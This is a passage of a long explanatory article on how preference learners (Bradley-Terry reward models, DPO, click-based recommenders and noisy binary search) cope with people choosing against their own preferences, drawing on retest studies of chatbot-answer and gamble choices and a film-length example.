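# Noisy human choices in preference learning: fitting the rule exactly or allowing for random deviations

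## What is a noisy choice, and how do machines learn preferences from choices?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. The data are comparisons, such as a shopper buying one kettle over another, a reader marking the better of two chatbot answers, or a contractor watching two clips of a simulated robot and picking the one that follows the instructions more closely. A program uses these choices to estimate how much people value each option, and developers use the estimates to rank products, train language models or control robots. But people sometimes choose against their own preferences. They press the wrong button, click on impulse, or face two options so close in value that the answer could go either way. A program that fits every choice exactly treats these accidents as preferences, while one that discounts choices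 too freely loses real preferences too.

Suppose a viewer on a film site willingly watches films of up to 120 minutes but now and then clicks on a longer one because of its poster. The 120-minute limit is the viewer's preference rule, the stable pattern that would produce the viewer's choices if no errors occurred. The site cannot observe this rule and records only which two films were on the screen and which one the viewer clicked. When a 100-minute film appears next to a 150-minute one, the rule selects the shorter film. Clicking on the longer one is a deviation, a choice that goes against the rule, whatever its cause. When both films run under two hours, the rule does not decide between them, so neither click is a deviation. The flip rate, written ε throughout, is the share of deviations among the recorded choices that the rule settles. If the rule settles 50 choices and 4 of them are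 deviations, ε is 0.08.

Noise means deviations that no available feature of the situation predicts, so whether the stray clicks count as noise depends on what the site records about each film. The viewer's clicks on long films look random if the site records only running times. If it also describes the posters, a striking picture predicts the clicks, which makes them patterned deviations.

Identifying a deviation requires a rule to check the choice against, and for matters of taste nobody can look the rule up. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that judgements of such qualities have no objective criterion of correctness, so his theory uses proportions of similar judgements rather than correct ones. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) reports a similar problem in experiments on gambles, where a theory of people's errors could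 not be fitted without also fitting a theory of their preferences. Researchers who need a known flip rate therefore write the rule themselves and simulate the person, or they take labels they regard as clean and reverse some of them.

### Scores, margins and the logistic loss

Most learners do not store a sharp limit. They give every option A a score s(A) and turn scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

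P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any difference between two options' scores to a number between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing option A. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's score rises above the other's. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

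Training uses the margin m, which is the model's score for the recorded choice minus its score for the rejected option. The margin is positive if the model scores the recorded choice higher and negative if it scores the rejected option higher. The logistic loss gives each pair a penalty of −log σ(m), and training adjusts the scores to reduce the sum of these penalties.

Suppose the site's model scores the 100-minute film at 1.5 and the 150-minute film at −0.5. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that the viewer will choose the shorter film 88 times in 100. If the viewer clicks the shorter film, m = 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the viewer clicks the longer film, m = −2 and the loss is 2.13, about seventeen times as much. Each record pulls on the scores with strength σ(−m), which is 0.12 for a click on the shorter film and 0.88 for a click on the longer one. If the same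 pair appears 100 times, with 88 clicks on the shorter film and 12 on the longer one, the opposing pulls total 10.5 and 10.6 and nearly cancel, so the difference stays near 2. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore settle on a preference for the shorter film even though 12 of the 100 records contradict it.

### What three kinds of system do with choices

A reward model is a network that learns scores from human comparisons so that a second program can train on them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of one-to-two-second video clips from simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, which took three to five seconds for an average query. The network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. Training with the logistic loss fitted the scores to the contractors'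 answers. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers often build the reward model from the language model itself, adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

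Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the penalised training problem has a known best solution. In that solution the probability π(y) of an answer y is its probability π_ref(y) under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and divided by a constant for the prompt. Here r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share that term, so it drops out of the difference, and the margin becomes

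m = β [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ]

An answer's score thus measures how much more likely training has made it. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, m is about 0.14. DPO minimises −log σ(m) over the comparisons, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much less complex than the older two-stage procedure. Each comparison again influences training with a weight that grows as the margin falls. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is large whenever the model and the label conflict, even when the label is wrong.

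Recommenders that learn from clicks have no explicit comparisons and must construct them. In *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) treat a user who has clicked on one item and not on another as preferring the clicked one. Two clicked items, or two unclicked ones, yield no comparison. BPR applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two items' scores and adds a penalty on large parameters. In one common version, each score comes from multiplying a list of numbers describing the user by a list describing the item. Earlier systems had labelled every unclicked item as a zero. Rendle and colleagues objected that a model flexible enough to fit those labels exactly would predict zero for every item it had to rank.

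Their own assumption is still strong. As they acknowledge, a missing click may mean that the user dislikes the item or only that they have not got round to it yet. The construction also multiplies errors. If the catalogue holds 1,000 films and the viewer has clicked on 40, one stray click on a 150-minute film generates 960 possible training comparisons. Every comparison between that film and one within the limit contradicts the viewer's rule.

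### Why a recorded choice departs from the rule

In the simplest account, a noisy choice is a slip. The person knows the answer but records the other one with a fixed probability ε, whatever the options are. Carbone and Hey call this the constant-probability story. The most probable preference rule is then the one that the fewest recorded choices contradict, as long as fewer than half the choices are wrong. Research on language models has largely adopted this account. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on unreliable comparisons, assumes random flips at a single rate because that is the standard assumption for noisy data. It adds that, for pairs, a single rate is as general as separate rates for the two labels, because swapping the order of the answers also swaps the label. If the film viewer's errors were slips, a 125-minute film and a 150-minute film would draw the same share of accidental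 clicks.

That seems wrong for a film just over the limit, and a second account makes errors more likely when the options are close in value. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, observed that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a most common value. He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment, so the fluctuations often reverse the order of two objects that are close together on the scale but rarely do so for objects that are far apart. Economists write the same idea as random utility, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random term and the person takes the option with the larger total. If the random terms follow the extreme-value distribution, which has a bell-like curve,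 the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available.

When two options are nearly tied, a person's choices can be less consistent than a fixed rule would make them. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a subject who can barely tell two objects apart and so may state the wrong preference, or who compares noisy versions of the true values. Some simulations now include this effect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) rejects randomly placed label errors as unrealistic, and its simulated annotators are more likely to answer correctly when the difference in score is larger. If the 125-minute film scores 1.0, half a point below the 100-minute film,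 the formula predicts that the viewer will click it over the 100-minute film 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the 150-minute film.

The evidence from people supports both slips and near ties. Carbone and Hey used the choices of 80 people who had each faced the same 100 pairs of gambles twice, several days apart. For each person they fitted nine theories of preference, once with constant slips and once with an error added to the difference in value. Constant slips fitted better in the aggregate, but individuals differed. For many people slips fitted better under most of the nine theories, and for many others the added error did. The search procedure could miss the best fit for constant slips, so the study may have understated how well they fit.

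*PreferenceNet* (2021), a study of auction design, surveyed people who had to apply a simple definition of fairness. Its hypothesis was that uncertainty would fade as cases got further from the borderline, but people made some errors however clear the case. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for such errors in their reward model. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not shrink to zero when the difference between the options is extreme. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so on the clearest pairs the model expects a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time.

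For the viewer with a weakness for posters, the error probability depends on features of the pair, which neither closeness nor a constant slip rate captures. Say the viewer clicks on the longer film in 2 per cent of cases when its poster is plain and in 30 per cent when it is striking, and one long film in five has a striking poster. The overall flip rate is then 7.6 per cent, which doesn't show where the errors fall. Thurstone allowed for a mild form of this, since in his theory an ambiguous object fluctuates more than a clear one, so two equally distant pairs can have different error rates. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, simulates a stronger form. Its "myopic" teacher compares two clips but gives each moment nine tenths of the weight of the next, so a moment ten steps before the end gets about 35 per cent of the final moment's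 weight. This teacher makes no random errors, but it reverses the true order when the better clip's lead comes from early moments and the weighting shrinks that lead below the other clip's advantage near the end. A learner can fit that pattern as if it were part of the preference.

Finally, the viewer's taste may change. Perhaps the limit averages 120 minutes but rises when there is no work the next day. Clicking on a long film then departs from the stable rule but is not an error that evening. If the limit varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a 125-minute film falls within it on 31 per cent of evenings and a 150-minute film on about one evening in 740. Single clicks look much the same under this account as under the near-tie account, but a changing limit produces clusters, because all of the viewer's choices shift together on an evening when the limit is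 high.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared varying tastes with the rival accounts in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, using two groups of 46 people who each faced 90 pairs of gambles. The best-fitting model combined varying preferences with a small constant chance of a slip. The distinction between varying preferences and random error also matters for a program that picks its own questions. In the simulations of *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), choosing questions cleverly helped when the answers contained random error, but when the person's underlying weights varied from answer to answer, it helped only if the variation was small.

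### How much noise, and of which kind

Researchers studying language models have formally defined two of these accounts. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) starts from a noise-free set of comparisons, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l.

- In an ε-mislabeled dataset, each label is reversed with probability ε, independently of the content of the pair.
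- In an ω-uncertain dataset, the label "y_w over y_l" appears with probability σ((r*(y_w) − r*(y_l))/ω), where r* is the true reward, and the opposite label appears otherwise.

A larger ω brings every label closer to a coin toss. For two answers whose true rewards differ by 2, the chance of a flipped label is 2 per cent at ω = 0.5, 12 per cent at ω = 1 and 27 per cent at ω = 2. Each pair in an ω-uncertain dataset has its own flip probability, and averaging these gives an overall flip rate. Other papers use the inverse of ω, called a rationality constant, which is zero for random choices and infinite for perfect ones.

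ω-uncertain data follow the Bradley-Terry formula with all scores divided by ω, so a standard reward model or DPO run already allows for near-tie noise. With enough such data and a model that can represent the true scores, fitting recovers the differences between those scores, divided by ω, and therefore the right order. The formula does not allow for slips that occur at a constant rate. Suppose a person ranks A over B and B over C, and slips on one choice in ten whatever the pair. The odds of a correct choice are then 9 to 1 for every pair. In a Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. That is a probability of almost 99 per cent, but the person chooses A over C only 90 per cent of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three rates, so the fitted model can only approximate them.

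Two Bradley-Terry models can have different amounts of noise, because the noise depends on how far apart the scores are. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels drawn from the formula, with no added slips, differed from their noiseless versions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) used the same kind of formula and tuned its constant until about 95 per cent of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. Lee and colleagues simulated one departure from perfect choice at a time, including a teacher with ε = 0.1 and no other fault. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) borrows their design but combines several departures. It applies short-sighted weighting and random choice together, lets the simulated users skip pairs or call them equal, and then flips each remaining definite label with a fixed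 probability.

An exact learner accepts only rules consistent with every recorded choice, which amounts to assuming that ε is zero and ω is vanishingly small. A noise-tolerant learner can keep a rule that some recorded choices contradict. Training a reward model with the logistic loss already allows for errors on near ties, and people contradict their own choices often enough to make this reasonable. The open practical questions are how large an ε to add and whether the errors depend on features such as the poster. A learner that allows for too little noise would treat a click on a 150-minute film as evidence that the viewer's limit is higher than 120 minutes, while one that allows for too much would also dismiss a real exception, such as a viewer who gladly sits through three hours if the film is a western.

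## How often do people contradict their own choices?

The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is to ask the same person the same question twice, which does not require knowing the person's preference rule. If the rule favors one option and has not changed between the two occasions, one of two opposite answers must be a deviation. A mistake that the person makes both times goes undetected because the answers agree. Studies of clicks on news articles usually lack second answers, and some treat a very short visit to the page as the sign of a mistaken click.

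### The same chatbot answers, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applied this test to chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same language model wrote both answers, once with access to notes about the participant's habits and recent life and once without. Participants marked one answer as much better or slightly better, or called the two about the same.

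Three days later, ten of them came back and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent), including 34 of the 46 (73.9 per cent) where they had first called it "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6 per cent) where they had called it "slightly better".

Turning these figures into a flip rate takes an assumption about how errors arise. Suppose every answer has the same probability ε of being wrong, and an error on one day makes an error on the other neither more nor less likely. The person then gives the same answer twice either by being right both times, with probability (1 − ε)², or by being wrong both times, with probability ε². The retest agreement r is the sum:

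r = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2r − 1, so ε = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2. For r = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and ε is 0.20. The flip rate is lower than the 32 per cent of pairs on which the answers differ because each of those pairs contains only one wrong answer. Out of 100 pairs judged twice, 32 would contain one error each and 4 would contain two, making 40 errors in 200 answers.

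| First verdict | Same side again | Agreement r | Implied flip rate ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

The lower agreement on "slightly better" pairs is consistent with the idea that people make more errors when two options are nearly tied. In a Bradley-Terry model, an error rate of 0.15 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.7, and an error rate of 0.29 to a difference of about 0.9. But even if the two groups of pairs were equally hard, a gap in agreement this large would occur by chance about one time in six, so the study is only weak evidence for the effect.

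If the error rate varies between pairs, the formula underestimates the average. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that nobody errs on them, and the other half have an error rate of 0.4. The true average is 0.20, but agreement is 76 per cent, from which the formula gives 0.14. Repeated errors also lower the estimate. Someone who wrongly chooses an answer because it is longer will probably do so again when retested, so a retest mostly misses patterned deviations.

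Changes of mind inflate the estimate instead. One question in the main study was about a presentation due the following afternoon. Anyone who judged that pair of answers again three days later, after the presentation, might well want something different from the answer.

The treatment of ties matters more. The first verdict favoured one side in all 75 comparisons, so a later "about the same" counted as a disagreement, just like a reversal. In the main study, 148 of the 821 judgements that the researchers kept were ties (18 per cent). If the retest produced ties at the same rate, about 14 of its 24 disagreements were ties and the other 10 were reversals. Leaving those ties out would raise agreement to 84 per cent and lower ε to 0.09.

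The choice of pairs, on the other hand, probably made contradictions less common than they are in ordinary preference data. A language model ranked 100 candidate pairs for each participant, and the researchers kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. Ordinary preference data contains more pairs whose options are hard to tell apart, and people presumably contradict themselves more often on those.

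The estimate also rests on only 75 comparisons from ten people. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement would run from about 57 to 77 per cent, which puts ε between 0.13 and 0.32. The real uncertainty is wider because some of the ten may be much more consistent than others. An ε of 0.20 is a reasonable working guess for one person judging chatbot answers, but a learner should not rely on the exact figure. The researchers responded by dropping the "slightly better" pairs and fitting their model to the 291 clearest comparisons. Such inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict a person's next answer.

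### Gambles, repeated days or seconds apart

Economists have been repeating questions for much longer. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked the same 100 questions on two occasions, each a choice between two options. They used the answers to compare extensions of expected utility theory, the standard account in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Carbone and Hey used data from the same design to compare error stories.

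*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) also varied the time between repetitions. Eighty undergraduates chose between pairs of gambles that paid tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, they answered each of ten questions several times, with the repetitions spaced apart and unannounced. In a later part, they answered seven of those questions again, three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repetition in the instructions. Only one randomly chosen round from these two parts was paid out, which removes the usual reason for spreading bets across rounds.

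Ninety per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were spaced out, and 71 per cent did when the repetitions came in a row. These figures include every student who changed an answer even once, so they don't measure how often answers changed.

Agranov and Ortoleva designed four of the ten questions to be hard, meaning that neither gamble was clearly better. On each of these, between 39 and 51 per cent of students varied their answer over three spaced repetitions. If each answer departs from the student's usual choice with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that the three answers don't all match is 3ε(1 − ε). The observed shares then correspond to an ε of roughly 0.15 to 0.22, close to the range for chatbot answers. On the other six questions, at most 6 per cent of students varied their answer, so ε was about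 0.02 or less.

A small difference in average payoff did not make a question hard. One easy choice was between a gamble paying 17 or 18 tokens and a certain 17. The averages differ by only half a token, but the gamble is never worse, and only 6 per cent of students wavered. One of the hard choices offered 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, against 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. The averages differ by more than seven tokens, yet 39 per cent wavered. Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated each student's attitude to risk, but the resulting differences in value still did not explain which students wavered on which questions. This is hard to reconcile with the near-tie account, in which the error rate depends on the difference in value. People seem to waver when each option is better in some respect, which a single score per option cannot show.

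### Changing the answer on purpose

More surprisingly, 61 per cent of the students varied their answers not only when the repetitions were spaced but also when they came in a row. If people vary because their tastes drift with mood or circumstance, they should give the same answer to three identical questions within a minute. They should also do so if they vary because they evaluate the options imprecisely, since someone who knows that the question is the same has no reason to evaluate it again. Another 23 per cent varied only when the repetitions were spaced, as both explanations predict, and 6 per cent never varied.

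Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate randomization, in which people vary their answers because a mixture seems better than either option alone. For example, someone unsure how much risk to accept might judge every gamble by the least favourable of several attitudes to risk. A cautious gamble and a bold one would then each look poor under a different attitude, while a mixture of the two would be tolerable under both.

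Other parts of the experiment also suggest that some students varied their answers deliberately. In one of the spaced repetitions, students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin decide between the gambles, and 29 per cent did so at least once. In a questionnaire at the end, 79 per cent of those who had varied their answers to questions repeated in a row said they had done so on purpose, typically mentioning hedging or diversification. People are not always good at explaining their own behaviour, and the questionnaire did not reward accuracy, but paying for the coin is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

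The economists acknowledge that the inference assumes tastes stay fixed while a question is repeated in a row, and their data cannot rule out tastes that shift from one second to the next. Small stakes do not seem to explain the variation, because half the participants still varied their answers over three repetitions when one of the hard questions had ten times as much money at stake. Participants also varied their answers when the questions did not involve gambles, with 34 per cent doing so in a choice between amounts of money at different dates and 42 per cent in a choice about how to divide money between participants.

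People who vary their choices on purpose can contradict themselves without making mistakes. A viewer who deliberately alternates between comedies and thrillers has a stable preference for a mix of the two, and no single click goes against it. The retest formula would still produce a sizeable ε for this viewer. A Bradley-Terry model handles this case rather well because it predicts the proportion of times each option is chosen. A method that reverses supposedly wrong labels would do damage, because it would make the viewer appear to prefer comedies.

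It is unclear how much of this applies to people who label chatbot answers. They receive no gamble at the end and have less to hedge against. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not judge each pair again until three days later, so the design cannot separate deliberate variation from drift or error.

### Where the claim of 20 to 40 per cent noise comes from

Papers on training language models often state that 20 to 40 per cent of the comparisons in preference datasets are noisy. The measurements behind this figure are of something other than the flip rate, which is how often people choose against their own preferences.

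Later papers cite Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) for the range. It defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference, and includes a table of published rates. Only one row concerns human labellers, with a rate of 19 to 37 per cent. The others give error rates of 15 to about 41 per cent for reward models and for AI systems that label comparisons. When a reward model disagrees with its reference on 26 per cent of pairs, either the model or the reference may be wrong, so the figure measures how well the model predicts the reference, not how many labels in a dataset are wrong.

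The human row comes originally from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could replace human judges in comparing chatbots. They wrote 80 demanding multi-turn questions, collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and measured how often two judges agreed. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Most of the labellers were graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues call their votes expert votes, although Gao and colleagues describe the labellers as crowd workers. The agreement rates compare different people, so they don't show whether a labeller would repeat an answer or whether the answer matched what the labeller really preferred.

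People can disagree with each other even when each of them chooses consistently. Suppose one viewer keeps to the 120-minute limit and another always picks the longer film. If neither makes errors, both would repeat all their choices on a retest, but they would disagree whenever a short film appears next to a long one. Disagreement can also come entirely from error. If two viewers share the 120-minute limit and each errs on one choice in five, they agree on only 68 per cent of the pairs that the limit settles.

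Even if every disagreement between labellers came from error, the disagreement rate of 19 to 37 per cent would overstate the flip rate, because when two people with the same preference give different labels, only one label is wrong. The formula for retest agreement applies to two such people as well as to one person asked twice, and it gives an ε of 0.11 to 0.25. Any real difference in taste between the labellers would lower these figures further.

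Later papers have repeated the claim with more certainty. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) says that 20 to 40 per cent of open-source preference data "is corrupted by noise", with many labels contradicting what people prefer, and cites both earlier papers for this. It also cites Anthropic and NVIDIA for annotator consistency of 60 to 70 per cent, which it takes as a sign that annotators are prone to bias and uncertainty. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is more careful, saying that 20 to 40 per cent of pairs "can be noisy". But one of its two references is a general 2013 paper on wrong labels, which cannot have measured noise in datasets for aligning language models because it appeared four years before Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on human comparisons.

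Cao and colleagues defend counting disagreement as noise. They argue that an algorithm that learns one preference model for everybody cannot satisfy two people who want opposite things, so their disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for that algorithm. This is true of how well a single model can fit the labels, but not of how the data can be improved. If errors are independent, asking the same person three times and taking the majority answer would cut an error rate of 0.20 to about 0.10. Asking three people with different tastes only shows which taste is more common among them, and a model trained on the result will still recommend the wrong film to the person who was outvoted.

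## What happens when a learner treats every choice as exact?

An exact learner starts with a list of candidate rules and discards every rule that any recorded choice contradicts. If the true rule is on the list and the person never errs, the true rule survives while its rivals drop out. If the person makes even one wrong choice, the learner discards the true rule too.

Suppose the film site offers the viewer one film at a time, which the viewer either watches or skips. The candidate rules are limits of 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 minutes, and the true limit is 120. Watching a 110-minute film eliminates 90 and 100. Skipping a 130-minute film eliminates 130, 140 and 150. After these two choices, only 110 and 120 remain, and the learner can tell which is correct by seeing whether the viewer watches a 120-minute film.

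If the site can pick the films, it can use binary search, choosing each film to split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. It starts with a 130-minute film, which the viewer skips, leaving 90 to 120. The viewer then watches a 110-minute film, leaving 110 and 120, and watches a 120-minute film, leaving only 120. Each answer removes about half the list, so n candidates take about log₂(n) questions, which is 3 for seven candidates, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. No other method using yes-or-no questions can guarantee fewer, because k answers can distinguish at most 2^k candidates.

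### One impulsive click

Now suppose the viewer makes one error. The viewer watches a 110-minute film, skips a 130-minute one, watches a 150-minute one because of its poster, and skips a 140-minute one. After the first two choices, only the candidates 110 and 120 remain. The third choice contradicts both, so no candidate is left.

The empty list means that something is wrong with either a choice or the list of rules. Removing the click on the 150-minute film would bring back 110 and 120, but removing any other single choice would leave the list empty. A learner could also add more complicated rules, such as "up to 120 minutes, or exactly 150", which fits all four choices. If the exception isn't real, the site would then recommend more films that the viewer doesn't want.

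Bayesian inference avoids the problem by giving each rule a probability instead of a place on a list. The learner starts with a prior probability for each rule, multiplies it by the probability that the rule assigns to each recorded choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With ε = 0.1, the learner multiplies a rule's probability by 0.9 for each choice that agrees with the rule and by 0.1 for each choice that contradicts it. A uniform prior gives all seven limits the same starting probability, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

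| Limit | Watches 110 | Skips 130 | Watches 150 | Skips 140 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.05 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0729 | 0.41 |
| 120 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0729 | 0.41 |
| 130 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.05 |
| 140 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
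| 150 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.1791, and dividing 0.0729 by this total gives 0.41. Each contradiction divides a rule's product by nine, which is (1 − ε)/ε. The limits of 110 and 120 tie because none of the four films ran for 120 minutes. If the viewer then watches a 120-minute film, the probability of the true limit rises to 0.73.

The learner doesn't need to know ε precisely to rank the rules. With a uniform prior, any value between 0 and 0.5 ranks them in the same order, from fewest contradictions to most. Setting ε to 0.01 gives 110 and 120 a probability of 0.49 each, and setting it to 0.3 gives them 0.26 each. But an exact learner sets ε to zero, which makes every product in the table zero and leaves nothing to rescale. The value of ε matters more when the learner has to decide whether it is confident enough to stop asking.

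### A wrong answer early in a search

Binary search can fail without producing an empty list. Suppose it again starts with a 130-minute film, but the viewer watches it on impulse. That leaves 130, 140 and 150 minutes as possible limits. The viewer then correctly skips a 140-minute film, and the search ends with a limit of 130. Both answers fit that limit, so they don't reveal the mistake. The search would also end at 130 if a viewer whose true limit was 90 minutes made the same mistake.

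Binary search is fast because it skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones, but only those questions could expose an error. Any wrong answer rules out the true limit, so if each answer is independently wrong with probability ε, a search of k questions succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. At ε = 0.1, that is 73 per cent for three questions, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty.

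In noisy binary search, the learner keeps a probability for every candidate and asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces the idea to Horstein's work on sending a number over an unreliable channel, where the sender repeatedly reports whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's current belief. With ε = 0.1 and the same early mistake, the film search proceeds as follows.

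| Film offered | Response | Probability of 120 | Probability of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 minutes | Watches (error) | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 140 minutes | Skips | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 130 minutes | Skips | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 120 minutes | Watches | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 130 minutes | Skips | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 120 minutes | Watches | 0.85 | 0.09 |

After two answers, the learner assigns the wrong limit a probability of 0.60. Asking about another 130-minute film would split the probability most evenly, so the learner repeats the question that the viewer got wrong. The new answer cancels the earlier wrong one, and after six answers the true limit has a probability of 0.85. An error-free search would have taken half as many questions.

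The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the site should offer a different 130-minute film each time, because the same poster could prompt the same click again. It also assumes that errors are equally likely at every length. If the viewer errs mostly on near ties, the search asks most of its questions where the answers are least reliable, and a fixed ε of 0.1 makes the learner overconfident. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg studied a model that assumes only that the probability of a given answer rises steadily along the list. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) continues that work.

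### The price of tolerance when the learner picks the questions

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that a version of noisy binary search finds the right one of n candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

(1 / I(ε)) × (log₂ n + lower-order terms)

questions. The log₂ n is the cost of an error-free search. The lower-order terms grow more slowly than log₂ n as the list gets longer, and they increase as the permitted chance of failure, δ, gets smaller. The factor I(ε) is the amount of information in one answer, measured in bits:

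I(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A reliable answer carries one bit, and an answer that is wrong half the time carries none. At ε = 0.1 an answer carries 0.53 bits, so the search needs nearly twice as many questions. When ε is close to one half, the information per answer, I(ε), is roughly proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which appears in most results about learning from flipped labels.

| ε | 1/(1 − 2ε)² | 1/I(ε) | Questions for 1,000 candidates (leading term) |
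|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 34 | 343 |

The number of extra questions needed to handle noise is modest at a flip rate of about 0.2, which the retest of chatbot answers suggested, but it climbs steeply beyond 0.3. Better algorithms cannot remove the need for them, because *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that any method needs about log(n)/I(ε) noisy comparisons on average, plus a term that grows with log(1/δ). For 1,000 candidates, a flip rate ε of 0.1 and a chance of failure δ of 1 per cent, the second term adds about 5 questions, bringing the minimum to roughly 24.

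A simpler approach is to run ordinary binary search but ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this method for arbitrary sets of rules, not just ordered lists. It shows that log(N/δ)/(½ − ε)² repetitions of each question are enough, where N is the number of rules. The denominator is a quarter of the familiar factor (1 − 2ε)². Fewer repetitions can be enough. At ε = 0.1, a majority of seven answers is wrong only 0.27 per cent of the time, so ten questions asked seven times each find the right one of 1,000 limits with a probability of about 97 per cent. That still takes 70 questions, around three times the minimum for noisy binary search, because repetition checks every answer, while the Bayesian method returns only to doubtful ones.

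### The price when the choices simply arrive

Most preference learners work with whatever choices people happen to make. Suppose there are N candidate rules, the learned rule may get at most a share γ of future choices wrong, and δ is again the permitted chance of failure. With error-free data, a rule that is wrong on more than a share γ of choices survives m random choices with probability at most (1 − γ)^m, which is less than e^(−γm). Adding this up over N rules shows that an exact learner needs no more than

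m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / γ

choices. For the seven limits, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 50.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird extended the argument to flipped labels in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Their learner picks the rule that the fewest choices contradict. They proved that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (γ² (1 − 2ε)²)

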